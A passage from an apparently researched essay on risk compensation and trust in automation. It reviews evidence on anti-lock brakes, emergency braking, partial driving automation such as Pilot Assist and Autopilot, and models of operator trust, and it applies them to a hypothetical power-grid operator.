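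Changes over time might help separate these explanations, because compensation should grow as drivers get to know their brakes, whereas misuse should fade. Two later analyses by Hertz and colleagues, reviewed by Mazzae and colleagues, suggest that the harm faded. By 2000, anti-lock brakes appeared to reduce run-off-road crashes, and the only significant increase left in fatal crashes was in rollovers of light trucks and vans. However, Kahane and Dang's long-term evaluation for NHTSA in 2009 again found more fatal run-off-road crashes. These offset the reductions in fatal collisions with pedestrians and on wet roads, leaving the net effect on fatal crashes close to zero. Crashes of all severities still fell by 6 percent for cars. Farmer and colleagues had earlier found that the brakes increased the risk of death for a car's own occupants and reduced it for other road users.

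Anti-lock brakes therefore improved safety much less than engineers hoped, but the shortfall does not measure risk compensation. Part of it comes from crashes in which another driver ran into the car with anti-lock brakes, part may come from drivers who misunderstood the brake pedal, and part comes from cars leaving the road for unexplained reasons. Treating the whole shortfall as the offset share *c* would greatly overstate the compensation that the behavioural studies found in ordinary motorists.

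### Stability control and emergency braking

Electronic stability control uses much of the same hardware as anti-lock brakes. When a car starts to slide away from the direction the driver is steering, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back. Breitling and Breuer write in *E-Safety* that it had reduced loss-of-control crashes so much that Mercedes-Benz engineers turned to rear-end collisions, which killed 470 people in Germany in 2005. Both worked for the company, so their claim needs outside support. Kahane and Dang provide some. They expected stability control and anti-lock brakes together to prevent a large share of fatal crashes, although anti-lock brakes alone had not.

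There is much more evidence on automatic emergency braking, which detects an imminent collision with the vehicle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which carmakers run with US government agencies, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reduction was 55 percent. The overall reduction rose from 44 percent with older versions of the technology to 53 percent with newer ones.

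These reductions already include any offset from drivers who followed more closely because they felt protected. If engineers could show that the system would prevent 60 percent of these crashes with unchanged driving, *c* would be about 0.18. But nobody knows the actual percentage, so the offset could be zero or fairly large. PARTS knew only which equipment each car had when it left the factory, not whether it was switched on or how the owner drove.

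The method might also miss some compensation. Like Evans, the PARTS analysts compared crashes that a device should prevent with crashes it should not affect. This corrects for how much people drive, and it would reveal closer following, because that mainly causes rear-end collisions. But if drivers became 10 percent more likely to have every kind of crash, both groups of crashes would grow in proportion and the estimate would not change. It is fair to conclude that emergency braking prevents about half of one common type of crash, even after drivers have had years to get used to it.

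Other devices in the same data were far less effective. Pedestrian emergency braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders by 8.5 percent, and lane departure warnings alone produced no significant reduction in cars running off the road. Such warnings can fail because drivers ignore them or switch them off, without anyone driving more recklessly.

### Hedlund's four conditions

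In his 2000 Haddon Memorial Lecture, James Hedlund proposed that people compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behavior, and they are free to change it.

The Munich taxi drivers met all four conditions. They braked often enough to learn what the system could do, it changed how their own cars handled, faster trips earned them more, and they were free to choose how closely they followed and how sharply they turned. Many of the motorists in the NHTSA survey did not meet the first condition. That fits the lack of a clear speed difference in Ohio, although drivers can get used to shorter stops without knowing the name of the device. In Oslo, dense traffic seems to have limited the drivers' freedom to speed, but they could still follow the car ahead more closely. Sagberg and colleagues had predicted more compensation for anti-lock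 brakes than for airbags, which drivers know about but do not feel working, and their results on following distance supported this prediction.

Hedlund's four conditions are less useful for comparing one device with another. Automatic emergency braking affects the driver at least as much as anti-lock brakes do, and its owner has the same reasons and freedom to hurry. The owner may well have bought the car because of it. If the first condition, noticing the device, only requires knowing that it exists, then emergency braking meets all four conditions and a large offset should have been possible. The condition fits the evidence only if noticing means feeling the device work, which most owners rarely do.

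Even then, it leaves out how people could use the protection. A driver can exploit anti-lock brakes on an ordinary trip by braking later and harder, and the car will still stop smoothly. Exploiting emergency braking would mean driving at the car ahead until the system steps in, which is frightening and uncomfortable. The OECD expert group's criteria, as Pfafferott summarises them, come closer to accounting for this difference. The group expected harmful adaptation when drivers get direct feedback from a device, feel safer because of it, and gain more scope for fast or extreme driving. In its summary table, anti-lock brakes had a proven harmful effect on behaviour and no proven safety benefit, while studded tyres also changed behaviour but had a positive overall effect on safety.

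In the control room, a relay that disconnects the transmission line just before the line fails would resemble emergency braking, because the operator gains nothing from triggering it. A controller that keeps the line steady all day offers a benefit that the operator can use every hour, as the taxi drivers used their anti-lock brakes. On this evidence, the controller is much more likely than the relay to encourage the operator to accept a higher load.

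The results for stability control are harder to explain. On a snowy road, a driver can feel it pull the car back into line, has reason to want to get home sooner, and can take the next bend faster. The conditions for compensation all seem to hold, as do most of the OECD group's criteria, yet loss-of-control crashes fell substantially. Perhaps drivers did speed up, but used up only a small part of a very large benefit. Or perhaps they took each intervention as a warning that they had been going too fast, and slowed down. A trial like the one in Munich could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning drivers to cars with or without stability control for a winter.

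## How do drivers change when the car shares the driving?

Emergency braking and stability control act briefly when something has gone wrong. Adaptive cruise control works for as long as the driver leaves it on, holding a chosen speed and slowing the car to keep a set gap behind slower traffic. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Adaptive cruise control and lane centering together are called partial automation, because the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Because drivers can use this help on every trip, one would expect them to adapt to it more than to emergency braking.

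When the car shares the driving, drivers could drive faster, follow the car ahead more closely, pay less attention, or learn how to satisfy the system that monitors their attention.

### Speed and following distance

Drivers show little sign of using driver assistance systems to go faster or follow more closely. According to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, on-road studies of early adaptive cruise control found a smaller proportion of short gaps when the system was on. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) cites a large European field trial that linked adaptive cruise control to longer gaps and gentler braking. In the Federal Highway Administration's simulator experiment, *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022), drivers with assistance systems went no faster than drivers without them, even after several sessions.

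With adaptive cruise control on, the gap depends mainly on a setting. The simulated system stayed half a second behind the vehicle ahead, about nine metres at 40 mph, however cautious the driver was. Drivers also choose when to use the system. If they switch it off in dense traffic, where gaps are short anyway, the gaps recorded with it on will be longer on average even if the system has no effect on them. The evidence is therefore reassuring about how these cars move while the system is working, but less informative about what drivers would do with the extra protection if they chose the gap themselves.

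### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

Drivers' attention is harder to measure than their speed. The most detailed evidence on it comes from two field studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the first, by Reagan and colleagues, 29 people from the Boston area drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks as if it were their own. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centering but requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts searched video of 139 hours of highway driving for tasks that occupied the driver's eyes and hands, such as using a phone or the car's controls, eating, and grooming.

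Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study. The first update kept lane centering active in more places, and the second made the reminders to hold the wheel more urgent. The researchers therefore divided the drivers into three groups: ten who drove before either update (group A), ten who drove between the two (group B), and nine who drove after both (group C).

| Group | Distracted, weeks 1–2: manual | Weeks 1–2: Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4: manual | Weeks 3–4: Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
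|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

*Share of driving time spent on tasks that took the driver's eyes and hands.*

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the second fortnight they were more than three times as distracted with it as in the first. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time with Pilot Assist throughout, roughly twice as much as when driving manually. Drivers in group A also took both hands off the wheel for 6.2 percent of their time with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, up from 0.5 percent in the first. Drivers in group B almost never took both hands off. Adaptive cruise control alone had smaller effects, in varying directions.

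These numbers are less reliable than they look. In the second fortnight, overall distraction differed significantly in the statistical sense between Pilot Assist and manual driving only in group B, where the odds of distraction were 3.3 times as high with Pilot Assist. In group A, the odds were 1.2 times as high, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.76. Group B's ten drivers also used Pilot Assist for a total of only 0.6 hours in that fortnight, so their 24.7 percent comes to about nine minutes of distraction. Nearly all of that time was spent on things like eating and grooming, and a few long episodes could account for it.

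Some of the change may also reflect who kept using the system. Reagan and colleagues think some drivers tried it cautiously and then gave it up. Their careful driving would count in the first fortnight but not the second, so the group would look less attentive even if no individual driver had changed.

IIHS's summary of its own study, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. That is true of the second two weeks, but apparently not of the whole month. Weighted by hours driven, the distraction rates for the month are about 11 percent with Pilot Assist and 14 percent without it for group A, and 11 and 12 percent for group B. An earlier IIHS article, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), also reported growing disengagement,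 but its ten Volvo drivers were group A, so it is not separate evidence.

Group C provides the strongest evidence of distraction, because it used Pilot Assist for nearly 26 hours. Unlike for the other groups, the researchers had recruited people who drove a lot on highways, and the training emphasised the system's benefits rather than its limitations. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan and colleagues suggest that drivers may become distracted sooner if they often drive on roads where the system works well. The hours fit this explanation. In the footage, group C's drivers averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, while those in groups A and B averaged less than 20 minutes in the whole month.

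### Two studies with more mixed results

The US Federal Highway Administration reached a more optimistic conclusion from its simulator experiment. It divided 48 drivers into four groups, who drove with no assistance, with lane-keeping assistance, with a form of adaptive cruise control designed for cars that communicate with each other, or with both systems. Each person completed four drives over about two weeks. From the second or third drive on, the groups with cruise control looked through the windscreen more and around the inside of the car less than the unassisted group, perhaps because they no longer had to check their speed.

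During the first and last drives, a deer ran or a barrel rolled into the road. The number of drivers who crashed fell from 11 of 12 to 9 in the group with cruise control only, from 12 to 8 in the group with both systems, and from 11 to 9 in the unassisted group. None of these changes was significant. If drivers had come to depend on the cruise control, more of them should have crashed on the last drive than on the first.

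Overall, more than 80 percent of drivers hit the obstacle. That left little room for inattention to increase crashes, so the experiment is a weak test of whether adaptation impairs emergency responses. The group with only lane-keeping was less likely to brake than the others, and its crashes rose from 9 to 11, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

The simulated lane-keeping system also steered only when the car crossed a line, so drivers still had to do most of the steering. Pilot Assist takes over that job too. Reagan and colleagues cite two earlier simulator studies in which automated steering seemed to reduce attention more than adaptive cruise control did. Perhaps automating one task frees drivers to watch the road, but automating both leaves them with too little to do.

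*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) is an on-road study from the AAA Foundation, a US traffic-safety charity. The researchers gave 30 people with no experience of automation a car with lane centering and adaptive cruise control for six to eight weeks of commuting. Before and after this period, they measured how quickly people responded to a signal while driving, since slower responses suggest more mental effort. Partial automation increased the effort, possibly because people were watching both the road and the system. The effort fell with practice, at least on easy roads.

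Over the weeks, system warnings became more frequent and drivers took on more side tasks. But Strayer and colleagues found no sign that side tasks increased more with the automation on than with it off, so drivers may just have been getting comfortable in an unfamiliar car. The Volvo results partly support this. From the first fortnight to the second, the odds of distraction during manual driving rose by 39 percent in group A and 53 percent in group C. In group B, distraction increased with Pilot Assist but not during manual driving, so familiarity with the car probably doesn't explain everything.

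### Learning the timing of Autopilot's reminders

Most cars with partial automation check whether the driver is engaged. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied Tesla's Autopilot, which at the time relied on a sensor that detected small turns of the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none, the display flashed blue and showed a message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, the car began to beep within about 15 seconds. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

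Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention reminders, 98 percent of which ended before the car began to beep.

| Week | Reminders that did not escalate, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
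| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

*Rates are estimates from a statistical model; lockouts are counts.*

By the fourth week, drivers were getting a reminder about every three miles, 26 percent more often than in the first, but they let 64 percent fewer of them escalate. The basic reminders also ended about 0.4 seconds sooner. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel still took about 2.8 seconds to put them back, but after a reminder they took them off again about a second sooner. In the period from ten seconds before a basic reminder to ten seconds after, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points.

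Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did something unpleasant. Drivers became better at answering the car's reminders to pay attention, but not more attentive. Some answered by moving the wheel with a knee, and in 14 percent of cases drivers stopped a reminder by turning a dial on the steering wheel.

In about half the cases where the video was clear enough to tell, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder came, but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. This had become less common by the fourth week, so more of the reminders were probably justified by then. The analysts coded behaviour only around reminders, so they can't say whether drivers became less attentive over whole trips. Short, frequent lapses might be safer than long ones because the danger grows the longer a driver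 looks away, but IIHS points out that lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are worth little.

One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three others had the rest. Three of these four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes of being locked out. The fall in lockouts therefore comes mostly from one driver, who learned to avoid them but needed many attempts.

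Mueller and colleagues suggest that reminders could start earlier or escalate faster for drivers who keep disengaging. A driver can learn a fixed delay within a month, and a changing one would be harder to exploit. The monitor and the driver would then be adapting to each other, and whether that made people safer would depend on what the monitor measured. If it still used wheel movement as its measure of attention, drivers would mainly learn to move the wheel at different times.

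### Letting the driver steer

A monitor can only react after a driver has stopped paying attention. Another approach makes it easier for drivers to stay involved. Some systems switch off lane centering when the driver turns the wheel, while others stay on and allow small corrections, a design engineers call cooperative steering.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who watched videos of highway situations and said what they would do. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed cooperative steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's did not. On a clear road, both groups of owners were about equally likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. When passing a truck and trailer close to the lane line, owners of cooperative systems were 40 percent less likely than the other owners to say they would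 keep their hands off, and 48 percent less likely when the trailer had been weaving.

Most owners believed their car allowed cooperative steering, whether or not it did, so their beliefs don't seem to explain the difference. Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that people intervene less when they have to keep switching the system back on. However, the survey recorded what owners said they would do, and Ford owners may differ from Tesla owners in other ways. The Volvo study has a little data on actual behaviour. Volvo's updates allowed more manual steering before lane centering switched off, and group C's hands-off periods with Pilot Assist averaged about 4 seconds in the second fortnight, compared with 11 for group A. The more urgent reminders could also explain the shorter periods.

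### Do these systems prevent crashes?

Inattention matters less if the car rarely needs help. Suppose an attentive driver fails to handle one dangerous situation in 1,000, and the car on its own fails in one in 20. If these failures are independent, a driver who stays attentive with the system on will crash in only one situation in 20,000. The whole benefit would disappear if the driver failed in one situation in 50, which is 20 times as often as before. A driver who left everything to the car would crash in one situation in 20, which is 50 times as often as with no automation. But the failures probably aren't independent, since heavy rain or a badly marked road can cause trouble for both the driver and the car.

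Real systems often need the driver's help, at least in heavy traffic. In tests for AAA's *Active Driving Assistance System ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), systems that require hands on the wheel had a notable event, such as poor lane centering, every 6.7 minutes on average, while systems that allow hands-free driving had one every 20 minutes. Not every event would have led to a crash, but drivers who spend a third of their time on things other than driving in such traffic would be complacent.

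Crash records suggest that assistance systems differ widely in their effects on safety. *Rethinking Advanced Driver Assistance System taxonomies* (de Winkel and Christoph, 2025), a review by SWOV researchers, collected results for 28 systems. Lane-keeping assistance was associated with 19.1 percent fewer crashes, driver monitoring with 14 percent fewer, and emergency braking with 10.7 percent fewer. (The much larger reduction that PARTS found for emergency braking covers only collisions with the vehicle ahead.) Adaptive cruise control was associated with 8 percent more crashes and ordinary cruise control with 12 percent more. Comfort systems generally did worse than those that intervene in an emergency, as one would expect if drivers compensate for help they can use routinely.

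The comparison has serious selection problems, however. *Veiligheidseffecten van geavanceerde rijhulpsystemen* (de Winkel, 2024), a related Dutch report, compiles differences in crash figures between vehicles with and without each system. People who buy cruise control may drive more, or more often on motorways. If the figures count crashes per car, and owners of cruise control drive 12 percent farther than other people, that alone could produce a 12 percent increase. Having cruise control also doesn't mean that it was on when the car crashed, and many cars have several such systems at once.

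*Lane keeping and collision detection reduce crash risk*, from the Dutch insurers' association Verbond van Verzekeraars, also found that cruise control, including adaptive cruise control, may raise the risk of an accident, and more so in bad weather. Extra mileage wouldn't obviously have a larger effect in bad weather, so this is a modest reason to think that the systems, or the way people use them, contribute to crashes. The insurers' data can't separate the effect of the systems from the effect of how people use them.

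IIHS is sceptical that partial automation has any benefit. In 2020, it thought adaptive cruise control might improve safety, but reported that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding lane centering. More recently, in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, IIHS senior vice president Jessica Jermakian said of both technologies, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology."

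The lack of a measured benefit from partial automation does not show that it causes harm. Only about 4 percent of registered US vehicles had both adaptive cruise control and lane centering in 2022, so a moderate effect in either direction would be hard to detect. Cars with partial automation usually have emergency braking as well, which leaves fewer crashes for partial automation to prevent. Investigators have found inattentive drivers in several fatal crashes with partial automation, but as Reagan and colleagues point out, such crashes are not representative of all the cars that have it. Any net effect is probably much smaller than that of emergency braking, and nobody has yet established whether partial automation increases or reduces crashes.

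### Is inattention risk compensation?

Some drivers take the risk of looking at a phone on a motorway because they think the car will protect them. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed owners of three systems. All three groups said they were more likely to do things other than driving when the system was on. Users of General Motors' Super Cruise were the most likely to think this was safer than doing the same in manual driving, and users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were the least likely. A driver who thinks this way and then picks up a phone is compensating for the added protection, just like one who follows more closely because of better brakes.

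People also stop paying attention because they have nothing to do. A driver whose car steers itself along a straight road for an hour may start daydreaming without deciding to or thinking about safety. Using up spare capacity, as in Fuller's theory, falls somewhere between this and risk compensation. In all these cases the driver looks away from the road, so recording where people look cannot distinguish them.

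Groups A and B in the Volvo study seem to fit compensation best. They were cautious with Pilot Assist at first and relaxed later, as one would expect if they were learning how well it worked. But in the AAA Foundation study, trust in the automation did not appear to affect how attentive drivers reported being, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on belief in protection. Tesla drivers who timed their nudges were responding to the reminders and lockouts, and they might have done the same if they had thought Autopilot was mediocre.

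To test whether drivers stop watching the road because they believe the car is safe or because they are bored, researchers could give everyone the same car and truthfully tell half of them how often it makes mistakes. Drivers who were compensating should start watching the road more, while those who were bored should stop paying attention about as often as before. The same difference would matter in the control room. Showing the operator how close the transmission line is to failure might stop her from deliberately using up the safety margin, but it won't help much if she has stopped looking at the screen because nothing ever happens on it.

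## How does trust in automation grow and fall?

The Volvo drivers who were cautious with Pilot Assist at first and relaxed later had probably come to trust it. Trust rises and falls with experience, but most researchers have measured it only once, with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) point out in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that two people can report the same level of trust at one moment even though their trust is changing in different ways.

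### Running a simulated pasteuriser

In a 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray measured trust from trial to trial. Participants ran a simulated orange juice plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. Over three days they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. According to Yang and colleagues, a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) says that the pump failed for one trial on one day and for every trial on another.

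Trust rose a little while the pumps worked and dropped a lot after the faults. Lee and Moray described the pattern with an equation:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust after trial t, P is the plant's output divided by its input, F records whether there was a fault, and a(t) is random variation. A₁ and A₂ are the weights given to performance and faults. The φ terms determine how much carries over from the previous trial.

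The carry-over gives trust inertia. Suppose that φ₁ is 0.8, that a fault immediately lowers trust by one point, and that the other carry-over terms are zero. If the pump works again on the next trial, trust is still 0.8 points lower than it would have been. The gap shrinks to 0.64 points on the following trial and to about a third of a point after five trials. If the fault continues, the total loss approaches 1/(1 − 0.8), or five points. In practice, the loss can be smaller. Lee and See report in *Trust in automation*, a review of the field, that trust stops falling once operators understand a persistent fault and learn to work around it.

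In *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) object that the equation doesn't explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these terms, and that it may apply only to this experiment. Dekarske and colleagues also question the ratings, because the instructions told participants to assess the plant's performance when they rated their trust. This may have made trust and performance look more closely related than they are.

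### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator with little trust in an automatic pump may still leave it on if she thinks she would do worse by hand. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), therefore collected ratings of both trust and self-confidence. A model that combined these ratings with each person's bias for or against automation accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variance in how much people used the three automatic controllers. The personal biases account for some of this variance, so the percentages don't show how much trust and self-confidence explain by themselves. Another experiment with different faults also supported the model.

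Gao and Lee later defined the preference for automatic control as trust minus self-confidence, a formula that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues reproduce. If an operator's trust is 0.7 and her self-confidence is 0.8, she prefers to do the job by hand. If a year with little practice lowers her self-confidence to 0.6, she will prefer the automation and may rely on it more, even though her trust in it has not changed.

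Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, even though it was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another study, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more when drivers knew the city.

Operators who switch to manual control may never find out that the automation has improved. Lee and See think this may be why trust did not fully recover in the pasteuriser experiments, since nobody can watch an automatic pump work while running it by hand. A small difference in initial trust can then have large effects, because an operator with slightly more trust may try the automation, see it work and trust it more, while another never tries it.

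### A worked example

A simpler model than Lee and Moray's shows how trust depends on the failures people see. Let trust T run from 0 to 1. After each success it rises by 0.05(1 − T), and after each visible failure it falls by 0.3T. If a share *p* of trials visibly fail, the average gains and losses balance when

0.05(1 − *p*)(1 − T) = 0.3*p*T

In this model, trust averages about 0.94 when 1 percent of trials fail, and 0.60 when 10 percent fail. One failure lowers trust from 0.94 to 0.66, and restoring it takes about 35 successes in a row. The numbers are invented, but the model has three properties that Yang and colleagues list for an average person: trust depends on its previous level, failures affect it more than successes, and it stabilises with repeated use of the same automation.

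If a controller fails in 10 percent of trials but its operator notices only one failure in ten, average trust is 0.94, the same as if it failed in 1 percent. The model counts the unnoticed failures as successes.

Trust can also affect how many failures people notice. In the last experiment of his dissertation, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. If an operator with no trust catches every failure, one with complete trust catches one in ten, and the share caught falls linearly as trust rises, then trust in the controller that fails in 10 percent of trials averages about 0.9 instead of 0.60. Lee and See describe the same process, in which people check highly trusted automation less, so trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

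When an operator's trust is based on outcomes, it can keep rising while the margin shrinks, because a smaller margin may not cause any failures. If each day on the transmission line counts as a trial, 30 days without a failure raise trust from 0.60 to 0.91 whether the line is carrying 800 megawatts or 860, even though the margin is smaller at 860.

Even visible errors may reduce trust only slightly if they do no harm. Yang and colleagues had 75 people identify pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Wrong advice reduced trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. If operators react in the same way, a loading error that the spare margin absorbs will worry them less than the same error when it trips the line. That would be a poor way to learn about a safety margin, but remembering pictures is very different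 from working in a control room.

### Failures are harder to catch when reliability is constant

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested whether steady automation makes people worse at catching its failures. Participants supervised an automated monitoring task while doing other tasks themselves. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. According to the abstract in NASA's archive, people with constant reliability detected substantially fewer failures after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, this difference disappeared and participants detected failures very efficiently.

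The experimenters called this complacency. It only partly fits the trust model, because the model treats every failure alike and has no term for how much reliability varies. Perhaps people settle into a routine when reliability is constant, and a change in reliability reminds them that the automation can fail.

Lee and See report that researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with highly experienced pilots, and again with rare faults. These repeats address the concern that twenty minutes with inexperienced participants and frequent failures might reveal little about professionals. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

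In a simulated flight that Lee and See describe, participants managed fuel and did a tracking task while automation monitored the engines. Those who took over the engine monitoring for 10 minutes were substantially better at detecting automation failures afterwards.

The learning controller on the transmission line changes every month, but if the updates only reduce the margin, its operator sees the same steady line as before, and the controller will seem constant to her. She may therefore be less alert than the people whose automation varied in reliability, who could see failures become more or less frequent.

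### Estimating trust from behaviour

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that infers an operator's trust and workload from behaviour, since operators can't be asked for a rating every few minutes. Its model treats each as a hidden state that is either low or high. Agreeing with the automation's advice suggests high trust, and response time indicates workload. The controller uses these signs to estimate both states, then sets how much information to show. More information can raise trust, but it also takes longer to read.

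To fit the model, Akash and colleagues had people search 15 simulated buildings for gunmen in each of three missions. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen while wearing light armour added 20 seconds. Light armour was therefore faster on average if the chance of gunmen was below 20 percent, so people needed to judge how far to believe the robot. The researchers then compared three ways of adjusting the display with a robot that did not adapt, and concluded that adjusting the display to people's trust and workload could optimise the team's performance.

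The model assumes that trust affects only agreement and that workload affects only response time. This makes the model much easier to fit, but a busy person may accept advice without trusting it because checking takes too long. The controller would then record high trust when the operator was actually overloaded, and might show less information when the operator needed help. The problem would be worse if the controller also learned from the responses it was influencing.

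### Ratings, reliance and attention

In a pasteuriser study by Muir and Moray, people used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted. They also monitored the automation less as their trust in it grew. But Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that the link between reported trust and reliance varies widely in strength. Workload and risk also affect whether people use automation. Similarly, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may rely on language models to save time or to explore what the models can do.

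It is also unclear what people are rating when they report their trust. Muir and Moray found that trust rested first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) followed the same procedure in *Revisiting human-machine trust* but found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. A rise in trust ratings is therefore only moderate evidence that an operator is leaving more to the controller. A record of how often she checks it would be better evidence.

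Checking less may also be sensible. Moray argued that operators who monitor optimally, balancing the cost of checking against the probability of a failure, will still miss some failures. Suppose each hourly check takes $10 worth of attention from other lines and prevents a $5,000 loss if the controller has failed. If the chance of failure is one in 1,000, a check saves $5 on average and isn't worth making, but if the chance is one in 100, it saves $50 and is. This tradeoff could explain why Parasuraman's participants missed failures only when they had other work to do.

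The operator learns the controller's failure rate mainly by checking it. If she has been skipping the check and an update raises the chance of failure from one in 1,000 to one in 100, she may have no new evidence that skipping it is no longer worth the risk.

### People who switch automation off

Trust does not always grow. People sometimes reject automation that would help them, which researchers call disuse. Lee and See mention paper mill operators who lost much of the potential benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them.

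Disuse seems to be common among drivers. *New IAG study* (Hines, 2026) describes research by the Australian insurer IAG and Queensland University of Technology. In a survey of 2,024 people whose cars had driver assistance, 60 percent said they turned assistance features off. The researchers also analysed 100,000 crashes and found that every system reduced the type of crash it was meant to prevent. Lane-keeping assistance, for example, reduced sideswipes by up to 40 percent.

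The 60 percent figure probably overstates how much protection drivers give up. Hines also reports that 57 percent use the systems regularly. If both figures describe the same drivers, at least 17 percent use the systems regularly and also switch them off, presumably by disabling one feature and keeping others. Suncorp Group reports a much lower figure in *New AAMI Crash Index research shows one in five drivers disabled their car's safety features*, based on a survey for another insurer, AAMI, which it owns. AAMI surveyed 2,007 car drivers in general, including people whose cars may have had nothing to switch off, which could explain part of the gap.

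Low trust is only one reason for switching a system off. Smy's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems study shows* reports that drivers in AAMI's research called the systems "annoying", "distracting" and "too sensitive", although 59 percent agreed they improved road safety. A driver can believe a lane warning prevents crashes and still turn it off because it beeps at every roadworks. In the worked example, this driver would have high trust but no reliance.

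These drivers have given up the protection itself rather than offset it by taking more risk. Likewise, an operator who switches off the grid controller stops its updates from moving the line closer to failure, but must then keep the line steady by hand.

Better instruction might reduce disuse. Insurance News reports that in the IAG research a single test drive with an instructor increased drivers' trust, and that only 19 percent of people who had recently taken a driving test or lesson had learned anything about driver assistance. But more trust in lane centering could also mean less attention to the road, so an instructor would need to show drivers where the system fails as well as how well it works.

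## Do findings from drivers apply to professional operators?

Most research on risk compensation has studied people such as drivers, who can switch off an annoying lane warning without asking anyone. A control-room operator works set shifts under written procedures, and the company keeps any savings from running with a smaller safety margin. Operators may therefore compensate less than drivers, or in ways that driving studies don't measure.

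### Five differences between a driver and an operator

Drivers set their own pace, so speeding up is an obvious way for them to respond to added protection. The grid operator can't decide how much electricity a city uses. Air traffic controllers similarly have little control over how much traffic arrives, and the National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) links their overload to dense and complex traffic. Hoyes and colleagues, following Wilde, list three ways drivers can return to their previous level of risk: driving differently, switching to another form of transport, and staying at home. An operator on shift can only change how she works. She is therefore likely to speed up less than a driver would, but she can still check the line less often, accept more load or step in later.

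The driver also gets the whole benefit of a faster trip and suffers much of the harm in a crash. An operator's share of both depends on her contract. Suppose that carrying 20 extra megawatts during the 2,000 hours she works each year saves the company $400,000, or $200 an hour, and adds a one-in-fifty chance of an outage that costs customers $50 million. The expected cost to customers is $1 million, which exceeds the savings. If an outage would cost her $100,000 in lost earnings, her own expected loss is $2,000. On a fixed salary, she gains nothing from the extra load and has a financial reason to refuse it. With a bonus of 1 percent of the savings, she earns $4,000 and has a financial reason to accept it. Risk compensation should therefore be weaker in operators than in drivers when pay is fixed, but could be stronger when pay depends on output, because an outage won't injure the operator.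 The taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo were also professionals with this kind of incentive.

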